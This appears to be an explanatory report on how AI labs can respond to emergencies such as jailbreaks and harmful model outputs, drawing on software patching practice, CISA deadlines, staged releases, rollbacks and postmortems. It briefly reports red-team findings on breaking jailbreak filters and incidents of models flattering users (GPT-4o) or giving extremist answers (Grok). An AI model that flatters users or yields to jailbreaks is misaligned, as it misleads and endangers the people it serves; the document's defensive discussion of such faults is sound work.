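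A filter can prevent harm without stopping every attack. The one serious jailbreak of Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to find, and testers made 198,000 attempts in all. An attacker who has to keep trying gives a company many chances to notice the account and close it. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who can't tell good instructions from bad ones gains less from such a model. The size of the drop varied, however, so somebody may find a jailbreak that does less damage.

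Delay helps most when an attacker needs many answers over weeks, as in making a weapon, because the company may find and block the method before the work is complete. It helps much less when one answer is enough. Only the first attacker has to spend the 30 hours, since anyone who reads the forum post can use the jailbreak at once. Detecting the jailbreak quickly therefore matters as much as fixing it quickly. If a company can update its filter in an hour but takes a week to learn of the jailbreak, attackers can use it throughout that week.

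## What emergency process would serve an AI lab?

An AI lab should first reduce the harm with a measure it can quickly undo, then test a lasting fix while that measure is in place. How long it should test depends on how much harm continues in the meantime, how likely the fix is to fail and how much damage a failure would do.

### How long should a lab test a fix?

Every hour of testing lets the original fault do more harm, but makes it less likely that the fix will cause a new one. The expected total cost is:

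(harm per hour × hours of delay) + (chance that the fix fails × cost of a failure)

Suppose a chatbot starts giving some users dangerous advice about medicines. The lab estimates that this does 10 units of harm an hour and that a failed fix would do 2,000 units. A fix released immediately has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Four hours of testing would cut this to 5 per cent, and 24 hours to 3 per cent. The last column of the table shows what happens if the lab first turns off most answers about medicines, which reduces the harm to 1 unit an hour.

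| Time spent testing | Chance of failure | Total cost at 10 units an hour | Total cost at 1 unit an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 + 200 = 200 | 0 + 200 = 200 |
| 4 hours | 5% | 40 + 100 = 140 | 4 + 100 = 104 |
| 24 hours | 3% | 240 + 60 = 300 | 24 + 60 = 84 |

Without the mitigation, four hours of testing is the best choice and 24 hours is the worst. With it, 24 hours is the best.

Another hour of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than the harm from an hour's delay divided by the harm from a failure. If delay causes 10 units of harm an hour, that threshold is 0.5 percentage points. The first four hours of testing exceed it, lowering the chance by 1.25 points an hour, but the next 20 lower it by only 0.1 points an hour. If delay causes 1 unit of harm an hour, the threshold falls to 0.05 points, so the later testing is worthwhile too.

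The lab needs only a rough estimate of the harm. With these figures, it should release at once if the harm exceeds 25 units an hour, test for four hours if it is between 2 and 25, and test for 24 hours if it is below 2. The true harm could be half or twice the estimate of 10 without changing the decision.

A mitigation can also fail. This one saves 56 units, so if its failure would also lose 2,000, it is worth using only if its chance of failing is below 2.8 per cent. Walcer and colleagues similarly recommend matching the risk of a mitigation to the severity of the outage. Surfing Complexity's *You can't judge risk in hindsight* (2024) objects to that advice because a sensible gamble can also go badly, so the bad result of the load shedding at YouTube does not by itself show that the engineers misjudged the risk. The objection is fair, so a lab has to estimate the risk of its mitigations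 by trying them out before it needs them.

The chance of failure is the hardest figure to estimate. A lab can start from the range of 5 to 25 per cent for software fixes, but no lab has published an equivalent range for changes to prompts, filters or fine-tuning.

### How long should customers wait to install a patch?

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied the same trade-off for organisations that install other companies' patches. They recommend installing a patch as soon as this is true:

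chance that the patch is bad × cost of recovering from it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from that

The left side falls over time because other customers try the patch and report problems. The right side rises as more attackers learn about the flaw. To measure how fast the left side falls, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 catalogued flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 flaws that had a patch, 20 (18 per cent) had one that its maker later revised or withdrew. Half of these problems took more than about 17 days to come to light. New reports of bad patches slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggest installing patches at one of those times.

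Their rule doesn't always choose the time with the lowest total cost. That time comes when another hour of waiting adds as much cost as it saves, which may not be when the two costs are equal. In the example without a mitigation, suppose the chance of failure falls steadily from 5 per cent at four hours to 3 per cent at 24. The two costs are equal after nine hours, when they total 180, but the total would be 140 if the lab stopped testing after four hours.

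Waiting to install a fix also works only if somebody else installs it first. Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. An AI lab can't wait for others to try its fix, because no other organisation will install it. The nearest equivalent is to release the fix to a few of its own users first.

Beattie and colleagues left out the option of turning off the vulnerable service, since they thought an organisation that could do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. For an AI lab, turning something off is often the best option, because the lab can disable one feature for a night and keep the rest running.

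Ten days would also be a long wait now. The Hacker News' *Patches Take Weeks, Here's What to Do Until Then* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that a typical attack now takes about 18 hours, down from four weeks. The article promotes a guide to security testing, so its choice of figures may not be neutral.

### Which faults are emergencies?

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by a general severity score, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They ask four questions instead:

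- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have already exploited?
- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. "Upgrade" in the table means the repair can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

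| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | No known attacks, partial control | No known attacks, total control | Known attacks, partial control | Known attacks, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Upgrade | Upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check |

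The check is a search for signs that an attacker got in before the patch, because patching rarely removes an intruder. Agencies must meet the deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told Mascellino he wondered who would make sure agencies really assess the risks instead of ticking boxes.

An AI lab could sort jailbreaks with similar questions, asking whether people are already using the jailbreak, whether anyone can access the model, whether the jailbreak works if somebody just pastes in the text, and how much dangerous help it gives. Anthropic's draft severity scale covers some of these questions. After closing a jailbreak, the lab could also search past conversations for earlier uses of it, as agencies must search for intruders.

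These questions don't suit a fault that involves no attacker, such as a model flattering its users. For such a fault, the lab should ask how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo the harm. Three days would also be far too long for many AI faults. CISA set its deadlines for agencies that must patch many separate machines, whereas a lab can change its system prompt overnight.

### The steps and where they come from

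The process below has nine steps. No study has tested all of them together, and several come from ordinary software.

| Step | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Put one person in charge | Software |
| 2. Stop the harm by the most reversible means | AI labs and software |
| 3. Write down what must change and what must not | Software |
| 4. Search for variants | Software and AI experiments |
| 5. Run a fixed test set for safety, over-refusal and ability | AI labs and AI experiments |
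| 6. Release in stages, prompts and filters included | Mostly software |
| 7. Rehearse the rollback | Software |
| 8. Give every temporary measure an end date | Mostly software |
| 9. Publish a postmortem | AI labs and software |

### Put one person in charge

Google's *Managing Incidents* tells an invented story about Mary, an engineer whose service is failing in one data centre after another. A colleague installs an attempted fix without speaking to her, and the remaining servers restart and fail.

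Google puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of the whole emergency response. Only one team may change the system. Another person keeps managers and customers informed, and someone else plans ahead. Everyone works from a shared document that records what people have tried. Google says this approach has shortened its recovery times, but gives no figures.

An AI lab may need the rule even more, because different teams may control the prompt, the filter and the weights. Suppose one team adds a prompt line about medicines while another makes the safety filter stricter. If the chatbot then refuses to say whether a face cream contains nuts, neither team knows which change to undo. Anthropic was not responding to an emergency when it had a similar problem in spring 2026, but three separate changes to Claude Code looked like one general decline.

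The lab should also decide beforehand what counts as an emergency. Google's engineers declare an incident if they need a second team, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour's concentrated work has not solved it. They would rather declare an incident early and close it than start organising a response hours later. The lab's incident commander should be able to pause a feature without asking anyone. When xAI noticed Grok's extremist answers in July 2025, it took hours to pause them.

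The team also needs tools that don't depend on the broken system. In February 2017, a fault at Google logged out 350 million users, and the engineers had expected to manage incidents through Google's own chat and video services. Walcer and colleagues recommend having backup channels and testing them. A lab whose engineers use its own model to diagnose faults should keep a separate version for that work, or be ready to do it without the model.

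### Stop the harm first

The lab should prefer the measure that is easiest to undo, provided it reduces the harm enough. It can turn off a feature or restore an earlier prompt without creating a combination that nobody has used before. Adding a prompt line or tightening a filter is riskier, and retraining is slower and riskier still. The evidence from AI labs is limited but direct, as the successful emergency responses by OpenAI and Microsoft both began with changes that were simple to reverse.

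Speed also matters when choosing a fix. A rollback is more predictable than a prompt edit, but restoring the old GPT-4o model took a day, so OpenAI edited the prompt first.

Before the team changes anything, it should save the faulty version, including the exact model, prompt and filter settings, along with some of the bad conversations. Google advises responders to preserve evidence of the cause as well as restore service. Without these records, engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault or prove they have fixed it.

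The team should then check that the mitigation works. The Hacker News article describes how a new firewall rule can fail because an older, broader rule overrides it, or because it matches only one version of the attack. Prompts and filters can fail in the same ways, so somebody should resend the original request and several rewordings of it.

Labs can prepare switches that turn off parts of a chatbot, so that they don't have to turn off the whole thing. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by the US agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC), suggests designing systems that can continue with some parts disabled. For example, a chatbot could stop answering questions about medicines and still help with delivery problems. Walcer and colleagues suggest triggering some mitigations automatically, but only where there is a clear signal of a particular failure. A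 sudden rise in refusals would be a clear enough signal, but flattery would not produce one because users may reward it.

### Say exactly what the fix should do

Before writing the fix, the engineer should list what must change and what must stay the same. For the chatbot that gave dangerous advice, the note might read:

- **Must change:** The chatbot must stop recommending doses of medicines, however a customer words the question.
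- **Must not change:** It must still list ingredients, answer allergy questions about cosmetics and explain refunds.

This takes a few minutes, and it would expose the problem with "Never discuss health" before any customer met it.

Mozilla requires something similar from developers who request an uplift, which lets a Firefox patch skip test channels. Under Mozilla's *Patch uplifting rules*, developers fill in a form stating how users would suffer without the patch, whether automated tests cover the code, and whether anyone has confirmed the fix in the test version. They must also rate the risk, give reasons and suggest alternatives, such as turning off a feature or writing a simpler patch.

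The rules treat changes to visual styling as low-risk and changes to graphics or to how Firefox runs web pages as high-risk. Mozilla notes that 56 per cent of performance-related changes caused regressions, but doesn't explain how it reached the figure. It also advises managers to be more careful if a patch has prompted a long discussion or needed many rounds of review.

Mozilla warns against "ride-alongs", extra fixes added to an emergency release because one is going out anyway. Each may cause another regression that requires another release. An AI lab should likewise leave unrelated improvements out of an urgent prompt change.

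These rules come from experience, and Mozilla has published no trial of the form. For AI, the best argument for listing what a fix must not change comes from the experiments on over-refusal.

### Search for variants

Next, the team should look for the same fault elsewhere. Linux developers missed tmpfs, and the developers of Log4j and React had to release further fixes within days. xAI restricted Grok's public account, but the chatbot kept making the images. An AI lab therefore needs to check its app, its public accounts, its other models and the version it sells to developers.

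The team should also test the fix on different wordings of the attack. Peng and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each jailbreak, which a lab could do in an emergency. The team should keep some of these imitations out of the training data and use them only for testing. Otherwise it can't tell whether the fix stops the attack strategy or only the examples used in training. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a prompt-injection fix worked well on one test but failed on two others.

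### Run a fixed set of tests

The lab should choose the tests before an emergency, so that nobody is tempted to choose the ones the fix will pass. They should cover at least three things:

- **Safety:** Does the model still resist known jailbreaks and avoid other harmful behaviour?
- **Over-refusal:** Does it answer harmless requests that sound risky?
- **Ability:** Can it still reason, recall facts, write code and follow instructions?

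Much of the evidence for this step comes from AI labs. Anthropic found the harm from its word limits only when it ran a broader set of tests, and OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy. OpenAI had also used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

A team can get more information from the same tests by counting negative flips, which are answers that were right before a fix and wrong after it. Suppose the score on 2,000 questions falls from 70 to 68.5 per cent. If the team used a different set of 2,000 questions each time, a gap of that size could easily be chance. But if it used the same questions both times, and 60 answers went from right to wrong while 30 went the other way, chance would produce such an uneven split only about one time in 500.

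The tests should run on the whole product, including the system prompt, the filter and any memory of earlier conversations. Walcer and colleagues describe a Google Calendar outage that came after plenty of testing, but the tests had not followed the same path as real use. A test of the model alone would similarly have missed the bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning.

A fixed set of tests can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of, so some experienced staff should also talk to the new version for a while, as OpenAI's do. The lab should be willing to delay the release if they have doubts. After each emergency, it should add a test for the new fault to the set.

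### Release in stages

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty new version fails 20 per cent of the requests it handles. Releasing it only to a canary group with 5 per cent of traffic reduces failures from 20 per cent of all requests to 1 per cent, and the team still learns that the version is faulty.

A fault that adds 1 per cent to the overall error rate is hard to see, so Google compares the canary, the small part of the service that gets a change first, with the rest. It prefers this to comparing the service before and after the change, because something else may have changed in the meantime. It also strongly recommends testing only one change at a time this way, and judging it by no more than about a dozen measures that reflect problems users would notice.

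An AI lab can do the same with a new prompt or filter. It should keep each conversation in one group, so that the instructions don't change halfway through, and compare refusals, complaints and how often people repeat a question. A new filter could also run silently at first, recording what it would have blocked. This shows how many legitimate requests the filter would refuse, but gives no protection in the meantime, so a silent run is suitable only if a mitigation is already in place.

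Most of the evidence comes from software. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The CISA, FBI and ACSC guide recommends a gradual rollout with the equivalent of an emergency stop button, and advises companies to consider how fast urgent security fixes should go out. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google contributed to the guide, which was published three months after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

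The evidence on staged releases at AI labs is less encouraging. OpenAI tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they liked it. Staged releases help only if the lab measures the right behaviour. Anthropic has promised gradual releases but has not published results showing how many faults they catch.

### What can a small trial rule out?

A small trial can quickly reveal a common failure but not a rare one. Suppose a lab tries a fix in 30,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5 per cent, so the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. For any trial with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level.

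| Conversations without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the lab's chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day.

The result is even weaker for unusual subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 is about allergies, the trial includes about 30 of them. The chatbot could fail in nearly one in ten allergy conversations and the lab would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A few hundred test questions about allergies would reveal more about this problem than thousands of ordinary conversations.

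The calculation also assumes that the lab notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, 30,000 conversations provide no more evidence than 15,000 would if it noticed them all, and the limit rises to 1 in 5,000.

At 100 million conversations a day, a trial on 1 per cent of traffic reaches 30,000 conversations in about 43 minutes but takes three days to reach 3 million. A short first stage therefore adds little delay, but it can miss rare failures, so the lab has to keep watching for them after everyone has the fix.

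### Rehearse the rollback

A lab should practise returning to the previous version before it needs to. The CISA, FBI and ACSC guide recommends written instructions for returning to an earlier state, along with checks that the return worked and safeguards against losing data. It also recommends regular drills and says senior business leaders should approve the instructions at least once a year.

In a drill, the team would find out how long the rollback takes and whether the older model still works with the current prompt and filter. In the invented case, with no other mitigation, a 24-hour rollback would allow 240 units of harm, compared with 40 for a 4-hour rollback.

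The team also needs to check that nobody has deleted something the older version requires. In March 2022, Google engineers deleted a database field after removing all uses of it from the code. But one part of the payments system was slow to receive new versions, so the live software still used the field, and customers could not complete purchases.

Experience with software strongly supports this step, because untested emergency controls have often failed there. No AI lab has published the results of a rollback drill.

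### Give every temporary measure an end date

Temporary measures tend to stay in place. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend deadlines for replacing them, and Google has the person responsible for planning track every way the system differs from normal so that the team can restore it afterwards. An AI lab should record who owns each measure, when they will review it and what has to happen before they remove it.

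The date should prompt a review, not an automatic removal. If a filter rule expired automatically, a jailbreak it had blocked might start working again unnoticed. Removing a line from a prompt needs the same tests as adding one.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, and narrowed the filter about two months later. OpenAI had to keep an instruction about goblins in its prompt until it could train a better model. Each instruction left in a prompt also makes the prompt harder to check.

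### Publish a postmortem

An interviewee named Jethwa told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that AI companies should report what changed, when it changed, whom it affected and how they will prevent a repeat. LeadDev thought Anthropic's account of its Claude Code problems met this standard. Labs should also publish the old and new wording of any prompt they changed, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4o, and describe any attempted fixes that failed.

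If everyone uses the same postmortem template, a company can learn from many incidents at once. Google has done this with thousands of postmortems, attributing 41 per cent of outages to software, 20 per cent to failures in the development process, and only 7 per cent to poor release planning. No AI lab has published a comparable breakdown.

The CISA, FBI and ACSC guide recommends investigating near misses the same way as real incidents, and looking for weaknesses in the process instead of blaming individuals. A fix that a lab stopped at 1 per cent of traffic would be a near miss. Publishing these cases would help correct the bias towards failures the public has already noticed.

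It is unclear how many failures postmortems prevent. Sillito and Pope describe a company that recorded the lesson of an outage and then had more outages of the same kind. A postmortem is more likely to help if each promised change has an owner and a deadline.

### Does the process take too long?

Every step takes time, and the harm may continue in the meantime. A lab can save time by assigning the roles, building the test set and practising the rollback beforehand. During the emergency, the team applies the mitigation before the slow steps, so most of the harm should stop early.

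In the invented case, each hour costs 10 units and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by half a percentage point. A five-minute first stage is easier to justify, because it costs less than 1 unit and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a full-scale failure by 0.05 percentage points.

Experts disagree about whether any step should be compulsory in an emergency. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires stages only for "nonemergency rollouts", and Walcer and colleagues say engineers may decide to bypass normal procedures if everything is already broken. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest keeping a short first stage even then. The figures above support keeping that stage unless the harm is extreme. If the harm is extreme, the lab should usually pause the feature, because an untested fix may not stop the harm.

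Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* sensibly advises companies to decide in advance who may approve a faster release and under what conditions. That way, a tired engineer doesn't have to decide in the middle of the night which checks to skip.

### What if the older model is unsafe too?

The previous version may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak or lack a safeguard that the lab has added since. The CISA, FBI and ACSC guide similarly warns that customers who stay on old software to avoid new bugs may miss security fixes.

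A lab should run its fixed test set on the older model it would restore in an emergency, and rerun the tests whenever it changes the prompt or filter. It should also keep a list of that model's known faults. In an emergency, it then only has to test that model for the new fault.

Restoring an older model can help even if that model is imperfect. Suppose the current chatbot causes 10 units of harm an hour and the older one causes 3. If the lab restores the older one while it tests the fix, the expected total harm is 200 units with no testing, 112 with four hours of testing and 132 with 24 hours. Four hours is again the best choice, and the total is 28 units lower than it was without the rollback.

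If the older model does as much harm as the current one, restoring it doesn't help. The lab can instead turn off the dangerous feature, restrict it to vetted users, or pause the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These measures also harm legitimate users, so the lab should include that harm in the hourly figure when it decides how long to test.
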